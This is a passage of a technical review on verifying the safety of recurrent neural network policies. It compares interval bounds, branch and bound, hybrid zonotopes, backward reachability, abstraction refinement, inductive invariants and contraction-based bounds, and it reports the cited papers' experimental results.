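The attack radius is 14 times the certified radius at 4 steps and 38 times at 14 steps. The estimate doesn't rely on the attack and also stays roughly level, which supports the earlier explanation that the enclosure's errors accumulate. The ratio between the two radii grows a little more slowly than the number of steps, so there is no sign of exponential growth over this range. That fits the method, since linear bounds preserve many of the relations that boxes lose. But each row is a different trained network, so the horizon isn't the only thing that changes.

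Ryou and colleagues found that certified radii were smallest for changes to the early pieces of an image. They explain that an approximation error at the first of seven steps passes through all the later updates, while an error at the last step affects only the final layer.

Jacoby and colleagues varied the horizon from 2 to 20 steps while keeping each network the same, which is a cleaner comparison. Their tool reported proofs for 1,919 of 2,850 queries and was inconclusive on the other 931. It generally reported fewer proofs at longer horizons. The tool bounds each memory unit with straight lines in time, which move apart at every step, whereas the unit's actual values typically don't grow much. The doubts about the tool described earlier weaken this evidence, since some of the reported proofs may be false. A longer horizon also allows noise at more steps, so some inputs may actually stop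 being robust, rather than just becoming harder to verify.

The extra computation needed for a longer horizon also depends on the system. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) studies enclosures for differential equations, where a verifier can reduce the loss of precision by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes. In one example, horizons up to 2 time units needed at most 10 boxes and 0.31 seconds, but a horizon of 4 needed 56 boxes and about 20 seconds. In another example, the amount of computation barely changed with a longer horizon.

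### What follows from "safe" and from "unknown"

A safety proof based on any enclosure, even a crude box, is as valid as one based on the exact reachable set.

An overlap with the unsafe region proves a violation only if the computed sets are exact, as Zhang and Xu note for their method. If the sets are looser, someone must find a real run that ends in the overlap to prove a violation.

Running the network on the suspicious inputs is quick but may not be enough, because the check has to include the environment. In the corridor, a convex set containing both cues also contains the input (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. Given this input, the network's memory becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the agent crashes. But no sign in the corridor ever shows that input, so the counterexample is still spurious. Even with the environment included, ruling out one suspicious run doesn't rule out the others in the overlap.

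A verifier can stay sound at any level of precision by rounding outward. In the extreme case, it could return the set of all possible hidden states, which is sound for every policy but proves almost nothing. To be useful, it must also keep the added error smaller than the policy's safety margin. This is harder because the policy and its environment fix that margin, while the error often grows with every step.

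In the shrinking rotation example, suppose the property is that h1 stays below 5. The box has a half-width of 4.25 after six steps and 5.41 after seven, so the verifier returns "safe" up to step 6 and "unknown" from step 7 on. The true value of h1 never exceeds 1.27, so the "unknown" results are due to the looseness of the box.

### Do inconclusive results just reflect bad policies?

A policy that is hard to prove safe may have only a small safety margin, since policies close to a violation need tighter enclosures. Some "unknown" results also come from policies that can actually fail.

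But two networks can behave identically and still get different verdicts. Suppose a linear memory multiplies its first unit by 0.9 and its second by −0.9 at each step, then adds the new input. A second network stores the same pair of numbers rotated by 22.5 degrees, with input and output weights that compensate for the rotation. Its recurrent matrix is

$$W_h = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

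Both networks give the same output for every input sequence. For the first, $\rho(|W_h|) = 0.9$, so the box's widths level off at no more than ten times what a single uncertain input adds. For the second, $\rho(|W_h|) = 1.27$, and the widths grow by about 27% per step. An interval verifier could therefore prove the first network safe over a long horizon and return "unknown" for the second, even though the two policies are the same.

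Experiments on fixed networks support the same conclusion. Ryou and colleagues checked 100 images on one two-layer LSTM, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.013. They proved 39 images robust with fixed planes and 89 with tuned planes. So at least 50 of the 61 images they couldn't verify with fixed planes were robust.

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang et al., 2022) gives a feed-forward example in which intervals were too loose to show that the outputs stay inside a safe rectangle. The proof succeeded after the boundary of the input set was cut into 400 pieces; checking the boundary is sufficient for the kind of network the paper studies. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reports the same problem for recurrent networks, where methods based on linear bounds often fail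 to certify robust inputs, especially when many activations have input ranges that cross zero.

Marzari and Marchesini conclude from their experiments that precision depends on capturing which combinations of memory values are feasible, rather than on tighter bounds. This is right for the corridor, where no convex bound is tight enough, but it seems too strong as a general rule, since tighter bounds alone more than doubled the number of proofs in Ryou and colleagues' test. That test covered small changes to one input sequence at a time, so the memories did not form separate clusters with gaps that a convex set would have to include. A policy that has to remember one of several cues is more like the corridor, so better bounding planes may not help it at all.

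## Recovering precision, and what it costs

The proof for the corridor failed because one convex set had to contain both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the verifier analyses the left-cue and right-cue runs separately, each set is a single point and both proofs succeed, but this takes two analyses instead of one. Most ways of recovering precision make a similar trade, and they differ in what they split and how quickly the extra work grows.

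### Splitting the inputs or the units

The usual procedure is branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle whether the property holds, it divides the problem into smaller ones (branching) and computes bounds for each. It has proved the property once it has proved it for every part, and it stops early if it finds a real violation in any of them.

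One option is to divide the input ranges. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) presents a tool that verifies feed-forward networks and can split either inputs or ReLUs. On ACAS-Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, splitting inputs settled 185 of 186 properties and splitting ReLUs settled 125. On a classifier of 32 × 32 pixel images, splitting ReLUs raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32 out of 100, while splitting inputs added none.

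Like the image classifier, a recurrent policy with a noisy sensor has many uncertain inputs. With two numbers per observation and 50 steps, it has 100, and halving each range once would produce $2^{100}$ boxes. Input splitting is therefore suitable for an uncertain start or a handful of possible cues, but not for new noise at every step.

The other option is to split an unstable ReLU at zero, so that it is linear in each part. Take the robot that moves a distance $d$ and then returns, with memory $(a, b)$ after the first move. The triangle relaxation allowed the next ReLU's input, $a - b - d$, to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although it is always 0. Splitting on the sign of $d$ removes this error completely:

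- if $d \ge 0$, then $a = d$ and $b = 0$, so $a - b - d = 0$
- if $d \le 0$, then $a = 0$ and $b = -d$, so $a - b - d = 0$

Splitting the ReLU at step 2 instead would achieve little, because the error arose at step 1 and the ReLU's output could still be as high as 0.5 in the positive case.

Lin and Hong use this idea for recurrent classifiers. They estimate how strongly each unstable unit affects the score of the correct class, keep the top five candidates, and split the earliest ones first. After each split they recompute the bounds for all later steps. They allow at most 31 splits, which is the number in a full tree with five levels.

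The experiment used 50 images, each fed in as a sequence. For each image, the permitted input error ε was raised in steps of 0.001 until the bounds alone failed, and splitting was then tried at that ε. For networks with 64 ReLU units, splitting recovered the proof for 32 images at 8 steps, 26 at 12 steps, and 12 at both 24 and 32 steps. With tanh units, which remain curved after a split, the number fell from 30 at 8 steps to 4 at 32. A network with 64 units has 512 copies of its units over 8 steps and 2,048 over 32, so five candidates make up a smaller share of the places where error enters as the sequence gets longer. A recovered proof shows only that splitting raised the certified ε by at least 0.001.

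Gated memories are harder to split because a gate stays nonlinear on both sides of any split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the split point that makes the new bounds as tight as possible on both sides. They compute these points in advance and store them in a lookup table, which took about 13 minutes to build for an LSTM. They then compared three sets of bounds on LSTM classifiers, with a limit of five minutes per case. The table gives the number of cases proved out of 100, and includes PROVER, the LSTM tool by Ryou and colleagues.

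| LSTM | PROVER | Improved bounds, no splitting | Improved bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 |
| 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 |

On the first network, better bounds added 19 proofs and splitting added 2. Splitting does far more for some feed-forward networks, such as one with sine functions, where it raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60. It may have helped less on the first network because an LSTM gate multiplies two uncertain numbers, and narrowing the range of one still leaves a product to approximate.

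### Hybrid zonotopes

Instead of creating a separate problem for each case, a verifier can store the cases in one set. A hybrid zonotope does this by adding yes-or-no variables to an ordinary zonotope. It consists of all points

$$h = c + G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b \quad \text{with} \quad A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = b$$

where every entry of $\xi^c$ lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and every entry of $\xi^b$ is exactly −1 or 1. The columns of $G^c$ are the continuous generators and the columns of $G^b$ are the binary generators. The equation on the right lists the linear constraints that the coefficients must satisfy.

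The two true memories in the corridor form a hybrid zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and one binary generator (0.5, −0.5). A coefficient of 1 gives (1, 0), and −1 gives (0, 1). The hybrid zonotope contains only these two points, whereas the ordinary zonotope with the same centre and generator also contains the line segment between them. A hybrid zonotope with $n_b$ binary generators is a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ convex pieces.

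*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) showed that hybrid zonotopes can describe a feed-forward ReLU network exactly. Zhang and Xu extended the approach to recurrent networks in closed loop. The graph of an unstable ReLU is two line segments, and one binary coefficient selects between them. A network with $N_t$ unstable ReLUs adds $4N_t$ continuous generators, $N_t$ binary generators and $3N_t$ constraints to the set.

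This growth is linear, whereas a list of all the pieces can double in length at every unstable ReLU. But checking whether the set overlaps the unsafe region can still take exponential time, because a solver must search for a permitted combination of the binary coefficients. This search is a mixed-integer linear program with up to $2^{N_t}$ combinations.

The constraints also preserve the link between a memory and the start that produced it. When the verifier computes a new set from an old one, it keeps all the old coefficients and constraints. Zhang and Xu pair two such sets using what they call the constrained product, which stacks the sets' descriptions and uses the same coefficients for both. In the corridor, the cue and the memory are both (0.5, 0.5) plus or minus (0.5, −0.5), with the same binary coefficient. A left cue paired with a right-cue memory would need that coefficient to be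 1 and −1 at once, so the pair is not in the set. The verifier can therefore prove that the agent turns towards the cue, which it could not do with separate lists of cues and memories.

Zhang and Xu use this operation at every step to pair the old memory with the new input, and again at the end to pair each starting state with the state it leads to at step $t$. The set grows with every unstable unit at every step, so the final program grows with the horizon much as an unrolled encoding would, even though the method doesn't build an unrolled network and Zhang and Xu describe it as needing no unrolling.

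### Choosing which units to keep exact

To limit the cost, Zhang and Xu keep only some of the unstable ReLUs exact. They first compute a range $[\alpha, \beta]$ for the input of every unit at every step, and give each unstable one the score

$$-\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}$$

Each unit's score is the area of its triangle in the triangle relaxation. The verifier keeps the $N_b$ units with the highest scores exact and relaxes the rest to triangles by letting their binary coefficients take any value between −1 and 1. A relaxed unit therefore has five continuous generators and no binary one.

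With $N_b = 0$, every unstable unit is relaxed to a triangle. Raising $N_b$ can only shrink the enclosure, which becomes exact once $N_b$ reaches $N_t$. The solver has to consider at most $2^{N_b}$ combinations.

The score measures how much error a relaxation adds, but not how later steps change that error. In the corridor with lighting errors, the range of the input to h2 widens at each step, and the scores for h2 are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015. With $N_b = 1$ the method would therefore keep the last step exact, whereas Lin and Hong's method would favour an early step. Ranges often widen over time, so ranking by the triangle score may keep late steps exact after much of the precision has already been lost. Zhang and Xu point out that their method could use other rankings.

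The main test uses two recurrent networks, one with 4 memory units trained to imitate two carts connected by springs and dampers, and one with 8 trained to imitate a controller that steadies the carts. The carts' starting positions were each uncertain by 0.5 and their velocities by 0.25. The table gives the running total of unstable units and the resulting size of the exact set.

| Step | Unstable units so far | Continuous generators added | Constraints added | Most possible pieces |
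|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 512 |

Setting $N_b = 9$ gave the exact reachable sets at every step, while $N_b = 2$ gave larger sets that contained them. Zhang and Xu show the sets as plots and report no running times, so readers can't tell from this test how much time the extra precision took. The horizon is also very short, since each step is 0.1 seconds and step 5 is only four steps after the start.

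The test provides little evidence about partial observability because the controller received the carts' full state, both positions and both velocities. The analysis also used the trained model of the carts as the environment, rather than their actual equations of motion.

### Working backward from the unsafe states

A forward reachable set contains the states that can follow from a given start, and a backward reachable set contains the states that can lead to a given target. Zhang and Xu obtain both from the same set of pairs of states. If they restrict the first states to the permitted starts, the second states form the forward set. If they restrict the second states to the unsafe region, the first states form the backward set. The policy is safe at that step if no permitted start is in the backward set.

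Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for safety proofs. The set of permitted starts is usually small, so fewer ReLUs are unstable, whereas backward analysis has to begin with every state that might lead to the target. Backward analysis is useful when the proof fails, because it identifies which starts are responsible. In the cart test, Zhang and Xu picked a small unsafe region, computed the starts that reach it at step 5, and ran the system forward from them to obtain complete unsafe runs. If some units are relaxed, the backward set may also contain harmless starts, and the only way to tell them apart from the unsafe ones is to run the system.

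Backward analysis can also avoid the gap problem. In the corridor, the unsafe memories are the pairs of non-negative numbers that differ by less than 0.5. They form one convex strip, so a convex set fits them better than it fits the safe memories, which have a gap between them. A blank observation leaves the memory unchanged, so going back through the blank steps gives the same strip. At step 1 the verifier only has to check that neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) lies in it.

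The same can happen when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, because a single convex forward set covers the obstacle even though no run touches it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a collision-avoidance case for a ground robot in which forward analysis could not prove safety but backward analysis did.

With disturbances, a state can have several successors, so there are two kinds of backward set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish states that may reach the target under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance. A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the states that may reach a crash, while a proof that the system reaches a goal needs an under-approximation of the states that must reach it.

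A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one because it has to search for states whose forward step ends in the target. Domain refinement makes the result more precise by repeating the search inside the set just found. For the smallest controller of a simulated aircraft, this made the backward set about 200 times smaller but took 15 times as long.

Akinwande and colleagues also combine the two directions, computing sets forward from the start and backward from the crash states until both reach the same step. A safety proof then requires that no forward set overlaps the crash states and that the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets. For a simulated car with a large controller, 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps took 409 seconds, compared with 2,928 seconds for 50 forward steps. On an easy benchmark, the combination was slower, taking 9 seconds instead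 of 3.

Their controllers had no memory and observed the full state. With a recurrent policy, the backward sets would have to contain joint states of the environment and the policy's memory. Many of these would include hidden states that no run produces, and the verifier could exclude them only by extending the backward sets to the initial states or by intersecting them with a forward reachable set.

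### Refining where the proof failed

Another way to save work is to begin with a crude enclosure and improve it only where it causes trouble. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Try to prove the property with a coarse over-approximation.
2. If the proof fails, take the apparent violation and check whether it is real.
3. If it is real, report it. If it is spurious, refine the part of the approximation that allowed it and try again.

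*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies this to feed-forward networks by merging neurons into a smaller network and separating them again when a spurious counterexample appears. The loop must end because finitely many separations restore the original network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) follows the same scheme and uses the spurious counterexample to decide what to refine.

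*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) applies refinement to recurrent networks over a much longer horizon than most papers do. The networks perform a task that neuroscientists give to people and animals, in which the subject watches dots that move randomly with a slight overall drift and reports whether they drifted left or right. The network has 7 memory units and runs for 110 steps. It waits for 10 steps, receives a noisy motion signal for 50, and gives its answer over the last 50. The output should end near 1 for one direction and near −1 for the other. A choice counts only if the output stays above 0.5 or below −0.5 at the end of the run.

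They checked two properties:

- If every stimulus value lies in a given range on one side of zero, the network makes the matching choice. There were 30 ranges, from very weak to strong stimuli.
- One large value in the opposite direction, early in the stimulus, does not change the choice. There were 48 cases.

The inputs during the waiting phase are constant, so the memory at the end of that phase is a single known vector. From there, Zhang and colleagues track exact polytopes. At each step, a solver lists the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur, and each pattern produces its own polytope. If simple interval bounds already show that a polytope leads only to correct answers, they discard it.

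They then tried two additions to stop the polytopes from multiplying. The first, refinement, begins once there are more than 50 polytopes. It replaces those that came from the same polytope one step earlier with their convex hull. If a merged set later overlaps both safe and unsafe outputs, the method returns to the precise polytopes that were merged to form it and follows those exactly until there are more than 50 again.

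The second addition is a search for invariants, which are polytopes that a step maps into themselves. The network applies the same weights at every step, and the permitted inputs stay the same within a phase. So if the memory is inside such a polytope, it stays there until the phase ends, and the method can skip the remaining steps. If a step maps some points outside a candidate polytope, the method moves the polytope's faces outward to contain them and tries again. It discards any candidate that grows into the unsafe region. Zhang and colleagues ran the two additions separately because combining them often gave worse results. Merged polytopes are larger, which makes a safe invariant harder to find.

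For comparison, they ran NNV, a star-set tool, in an exact and an approximate mode. Each range had a time limit of 6,000 seconds. The table shows how many ranges each method settled for the first property and its average time in seconds, counting each timeout as 6,000.

| Ranges | Exact polytopes | With refinement | With invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 that intervals could settle | 19 (0.2) | 19 (0.2) | 19 (0.2) | 16 (948) | 19 (22) |
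| 8 harder, positive | 4 (3,105) | 7 (2,217) | 8 (1,134) | 0 (6,000) | 3 (449) |
| 3 harder, negative | 0 (6,000) | 0 (6,000) | 0 (6,000) | 3 (0.5) | 3 (0.5) |

The property held for 27 of the 30 ranges and failed for the three with the weakest positive stimulus. Invariants settled all eight harder positive ranges, while approximate NNV finished quickly but was too coarse to settle five of them.

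The result was reversed on the negative ranges. On the positive ranges, the number of polytopes grew rapidly. On the negative ranges, it stayed small, but the polytopes' number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps. The polytope methods timed out because they have to compute every face. Star sets avoid that computation and finished in half a second.

For the second property, invariants settled 23 of the 48 cases, taking an average of 804 seconds per settled case, while exact NNV settled 29, taking an average of 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also tried SPACER, a general model checker that works backward from a violation using exact arithmetic. It could settle variants of the first property, but took over 20 hours because the exact numbers became too long. The researchers' own tools use floating-point arithmetic and could make small rounding errors, which the researchers consider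 insignificant.

This task needs memory, because the network answers after the stimulus has ended. But the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so there was no feedback between policy and environment to analyse.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The previous section described two networks that behave identically, but intervals can verify only one of them. So it makes sense to look during training for a network that is easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues did this by adapting an earlier method that encourages ReLUs to stay stable. They report a much smaller network that performed the task just as well, which is partly why 7 units were enough.

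The evidence from feed-forward networks is encouraging. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes classifiers of 224 × 224 pixel images that were trained with verification in mind. They reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes on over 90% of the test images. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the exact output sets of a feed-forward ReLU network during training. Shi and colleagues trained most of their test networks on deliberately perturbed inputs, because verifying ordinarily trained networks would have required a much smaller ε.

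Training for verifiability is done once, whereas splitting must be repeated for every property. However, the proof applies only to the new policy, so training doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing one. The new policy may also earn less reward than the old one.

### Why the tests stay small

All the methods that keep the network fixed pay for precision by considering more cases, but they pay in different ways:

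| Method | Memory units | Steps | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 12 | 5 | One binary variable per exact unit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 | 110 | Exact polytopes, merged or skipped where possible |
| Lin and Hong | 4 to 128 | 1 to 45 | Up to 31 splits |
| Shi and colleagues | 32 or 64 | 4 or 7 | As many splits as fit into 5 minutes |

Only the first two aim for exact sets, and both use tiny memories. Lin and Hong, and Shi and colleagues, handle larger memories by accepting "unknown" as a result when the budget runs out. They tested classifiers rather than policies, with small errors in the input.

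Small memories and short horizons limit the number of unstable units. In the cart test, that number grew by about two per step. At that rate it would reach about 100 after 50 steps, with up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Solvers can skip many of these, but not always enough to finish in time. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, hybrid zonotopes proved four properties of a network with 75 hidden units in 6 seconds, against about 95 seconds for the fastest splitting methods. On the larger ACAS-Xu networks they settled only 36 of the 186 properties, and on the image classifier they timed out every time. A memory with 12 units has 72 unit copies after six steps, although not all are unstable.

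The 110-step result is exceptional because of its task as well as its method. The inputs stayed in the same range for 50 steps at a time, so one invariant could replace dozens of steps of analysis. By contrast, a policy that moves through a building gets different observations in every room, and its own actions determine which observations come next.

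## Bounds that hold for any number of steps

A verifier that propagates an enclosure needs a new set for every step, and a proof for 50 steps does not cover step 51. An inductive invariant is a single set that covers every step. Zhang and colleagues' decision-task networks are a first example, where one polytope replaced dozens of steps of analysis.

### Three conditions

For a policy in its environment, an invariant is a set $I$ of joint states. It proves safety if it meets three conditions:

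1. It contains every joint state in which a run can start.
2. No step leaves it. If a joint state is in $I$, so is every joint state that can follow it.
3. It contains no unsafe joint state.

The run starts in $I$ by the first condition, and each step keeps it in $I$ by the second. By induction the run is in $I$ at every step, so by the third condition it is never unsafe. The verifier has to analyse only one step, but from every joint state in $I$, including those that no run reaches.

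In the original corridor, let $I$ contain the joint states in which the agent is at the sign with memory (0, 0) and those in which it is past the sign with memory (1, 0) or (0, 1). The cue moves the agent from the first kind of state to the second, blank observations don't change the memory, and the agent turns at the junction with either memory. This proves that the policy is safe in corridors of any length.

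An invariant can be much larger than the set of all joint states reachable at any step, which is the smallest set that meets the first two conditions. For example, *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) notes that the box from −1 to 1 in every unit is invariant for a GRU under any input. A GRU's new memory is a weighted average of its old memory and a tanh value, so a memory that starts in that range stays there. This bound holds for any number of steps, but it rarely excludes the unsafe memories.

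Conversely, a bound can hold at every step and still fail the second condition. When the memory that rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step starts with both units between −1 and 1, neither unit ever exceeds 1.28 in magnitude. But the box of half-width 1.28 has a corner at (1.28, −1.28), and one step from there gives h1 = 1.63, which is outside the box. No run reaches that corner, but the second condition applies to every point in the box.

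The disc of radius √2 around the origin contains the starting square, and every step brings each of its points closer to the centre. The hidden state therefore never leaves the disc, so h1 stays below 5 for any number of steps. Interval propagation could prove this bound only up to step 6.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues turn these conditions into questions about an ordinary feed-forward network. Their toy example has one memory unit $m$ and one input $x$ between −3 and 3. At each step it computes

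$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + x)$$

and uses $v$ both as its output and as the next memory. The memory starts at 0, and the property is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

Unrolling would make five copies of this network. The snapshot network is a single copy with two changes. The memory unit becomes an ordinary input that can take any value the invariant allows, and the time $t$ becomes an extra input between 1 and 5. Together, these changes add one neuron, whatever the horizon.

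The invariant is $m \le 3(t-1)$, where $m$ is the memory at the beginning of step $t$. There are three checks:

- **Start:** at $t = 1$ the memory is 0 and so is the bound.
- **Step:** if $m \le 3(t-1)$ and $x \le 3$, then $v \le 3t$, which is the bound for step $t+1$.
- **Property:** at $t = 5$ the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

The first check is trivial. For each of the other two, a feed-forward verifier searches the snapshot network for a violation. If it finds none, the property holds, but any violation it finds may be spurious.

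The bound $3(t-1)$ is valid at every step, but it keeps rising, so it proves the property only up to a stated maximum step. This restriction reflects the network's actual behavior, because six inputs of 3 in a row make the output 18. Proving a fixed limit for all time requires a bound that never exceeds that limit. Suppose the network halved its old memory before adding the input. Then $m \le 6$ would be invariant, because half of 6, plus 3, is 6, and the output would never exceed 6.

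### Searching for a bound

Jacoby and colleagues look only for bounds that are straight lines in time:

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

They chose this template because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints. With one memory unit, a binary search finds the slope. The search raises the line if the step check fails, and lowers it if the step check succeeds but the property check fails.

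In the toy example, a search between −10 and 10 would try slopes of 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125. The slopes 0 and 2.5 fail the step check because a first input of 3 violates both. The slopes 5 and 3.75 pass it but allow outputs as high as 23 and 18, which is too high for the proof. A slope of 3.125 limits the output to 15.5, which completes the proof. If the search narrows down to the best line without finding a proof, the answer is "unknown".

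Sometimes no linear bound is tight enough to prove the property. In another example from Jacoby and colleagues, a second recurrent layer adds up the outputs of the first, and the property is that the total stays below 60 for five steps. The true maximum is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. They propose the bound $9(t-1)$ for the second memory, which holds for those five steps. But if all the weights are 1, as their calculation implies, the bound fails the step check. At step 4 the memory could be 27 and the first layer could add 12, giving 39, while the bound for the next step is 36. They justify the bound by adding up all the steps, which a check of a single step cannot do. The lowest line that passes at all five steps has slope 15, and it allows an output of 75, above the limit of 60. The curve $3t(t-1)/2$ passes the step check and gives a maximum output of exactly 45, but it is not a linear constraint.

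### Several units in one layer

When a layer has several memory units, the bound on each one depends on the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with two units:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - x), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a + x)$$

The input is again between −3 and 3, and the horizon is three steps. Suppose the upper slopes are 8 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The bound on $a$ passes its check, but the bound on $b$ fails, because a first input of 3 makes $b = 3$. Raising the slope for $b$ to 3 fixes this, but then the bound on $a$ fails, because at step 3 $a$ could reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, which is above its limit of 24. The slope for $a$ has to rise to 9.

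To avoid this back and forth, Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program that chooses all the slopes in a layer together and keeps the upper and lower lines close. The solver either returns valid slopes or shows that none exist. If the property check then fails, they run the solver again and require every bound to be slightly tighter. The program must include every time step up to the maximum, but only for one layer at a time, and in their experiments it was never the bottleneck.

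With slopes of 9 and 3, the bounds allow $a$ to reach 27 after three steps, while its true maximum is 9. Much of this gap comes from bounding the units separately. After the first step, at most one of $a$ and $b$ is above zero, because one receives $-x$ and the other $x$. Even the tightest separate bounds, 0 to 3 for each, allow both to be 3 at once. From there $a$ could reach 9 after the second step, but it never exceeds 6 in a real run.

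### The speaker-recognition tests

Jacoby and colleagues' main experiment used the six speaker-recognition networks from the comparison with star sets. Each has about 220 neurons, most of them in five layers without memory. The experiment ran 475 queries on each network, one for each of the 25 inputs at each horizon from 2 to 20 steps.

| Memory units per layer | Reported as proved | Left unproved |
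|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 475 | 0 |
| 4 | 336 | 139 |
| 4 and 2 | 329 | 146 |
| 4 and 4 | 240 | 235 |
| 8 | 64 | 411 |

For the layer with eight units, the tool reported proofs for all 25 inputs at two steps, for 5 at three steps, and for 2 at every longer horizon. This fits the two-unit example, since with more units in a layer, the bounds can include more combinations of unit values that never occur.

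Longer horizons are also harder because a line that is steep enough for the first step has to keep that slope at every later step. In the network that halves its memory, the line needs a slope of 3, so it allows a memory of 57 at step 20, although the true limit is 6.

The median query took 5.39 seconds and the slowest took 5,701. Step checks took about 85% of the time. On a separate, smaller network, the unrolling tool RNSVerify's running time grew much faster with the horizon than the invariant method's. For one query with 180 steps, the invariant method took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. The star-set results described earlier cast doubt on some of the reported proofs, but the speed advantage is expected because the snapshot network does not grow with the number of steps.

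### Memories that forget

Control theory offers a way to get a permanent bound directly from the weights. A memory update $u$ is contracting if there is a number $\lambda < 1$ such that, for all memories $h$ and $h'$ and every input $x$,

$$\|u(h, x) - u(h', x)\| \le \lambda\, \|h - h'\|$$

Two copies of the network that start with different memories and receive the same inputs therefore become more alike with each step. Miller and Hardt (2018) show in *Stable Recurrent Models* that the plain update contracts if $\|W_h\| < 1$, where $\|W_h\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. This holds because the input terms are the same in both copies and cancel, the matrix shrinks the remaining difference, and a ReLU or tanh never enlarges it.

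A bounded invariant follows. Let $c$ be the largest length that the memory can have after one step from zero. Comparing any memory $h$ with the zero memory gives

$$\|u(h, x)\| \le \lambda\,\|h\| + c$$

If $\|h\|$ is at most $c/(1-\lambda)$, then so is the right-hand side. The ball with that radius is therefore invariant for any sequence of permitted inputs. For the network that halves its memory, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 3$, so the radius is 6, as before. *Naju* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for a gated memory whose forget factors never exceed some number below 1.

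The ball may still be too large to exclude the unsafe memories. For sensor noise, the same argument gives a more useful bound. If noise changes each update by at most $d$, the noisy memory never differs from the exact one by more than $d/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, the difference is at most 0.1 after any number of steps. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives a condition under which GRUs have a similar property.

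Contraction also makes a fixed horizon sufficient. Miller and Hardt prove that a contracting network gives nearly the same result if it is given only its most recent inputs. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, dropping all inputs older than 66 steps changes the memory by less than 0.01. A proof that covers all permitted sequences of up to 66 inputs, with a margin of 0.01 in the memory, therefore covers runs of any length.

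The condition $\|W_h\| < 1$ is stricter than necessary. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions for plain networks, in the form of matrix inequalities. Conditions for LSTMs tend to be more restrictive because of the gates. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM condition by first finding a set that the LSTM's state cannot leave, so the condition has to hold only within that set.

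### Why a policy with a cue cannot simply forget

In the corridor, the left-cue and right-cue runs have the same inputs after the sign. Suppose their memories at that point are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a distance of 1.41 apart. For the agent to turn in opposite directions in the two runs, the memories must still be at least 0.71 apart at the junction. If the memory contracts with $\lambda = 0.9$, the distance falls below this after seven blank steps, so the agent fails after at least one of the cues. With $\lambda = 0.99$, this takes 69 steps. An agent that turned towards whichever component was larger could still turn correctly after more blank steps, but any fixed amount of noise would eventually exceed the difference.

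The original corridor network doesn't contract, because its recurrent matrix is the identity and differences between hidden states never shrink. It is safe for any number of steps because of the invariant given at the start of this section. Contraction is one way to obtain an invariant, but it doesn't suit this task.

A contracting memory can also have only one resting point under a constant input, because each update would bring any two closer together, and resting points don't move. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) found in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* that most standard networks begin training with a single stable resting point. On tasks that need long memory, including Bakker's maze, the networks learned only once they had more than one. Training on such tasks therefore tends to push policies away from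 contraction.

Holding a cue is also difficult in practice. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports eight training runs per setting in a similar maze. The policies reliably kept a one-bit cue over corridors of up to 20 cells, but only three to six of the eight did so at 40 to 80 cells. With a two-bit cue, six of the eight kept it at 5 cells, one at 20, and none at 40.

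How much contraction reduces performance depends on the task. When Miller and Hardt forced LSTMs to meet their stability condition, the networks predicted music as well as unconstrained ones, but their perplexity (an error measure) on predicting the next word of a text rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Plain networks performed almost as well with the constraint as without it. Miller and Hardt point out that when the two versions perform equally well, either the task does not need long memory or the unconstrained network does not have it.

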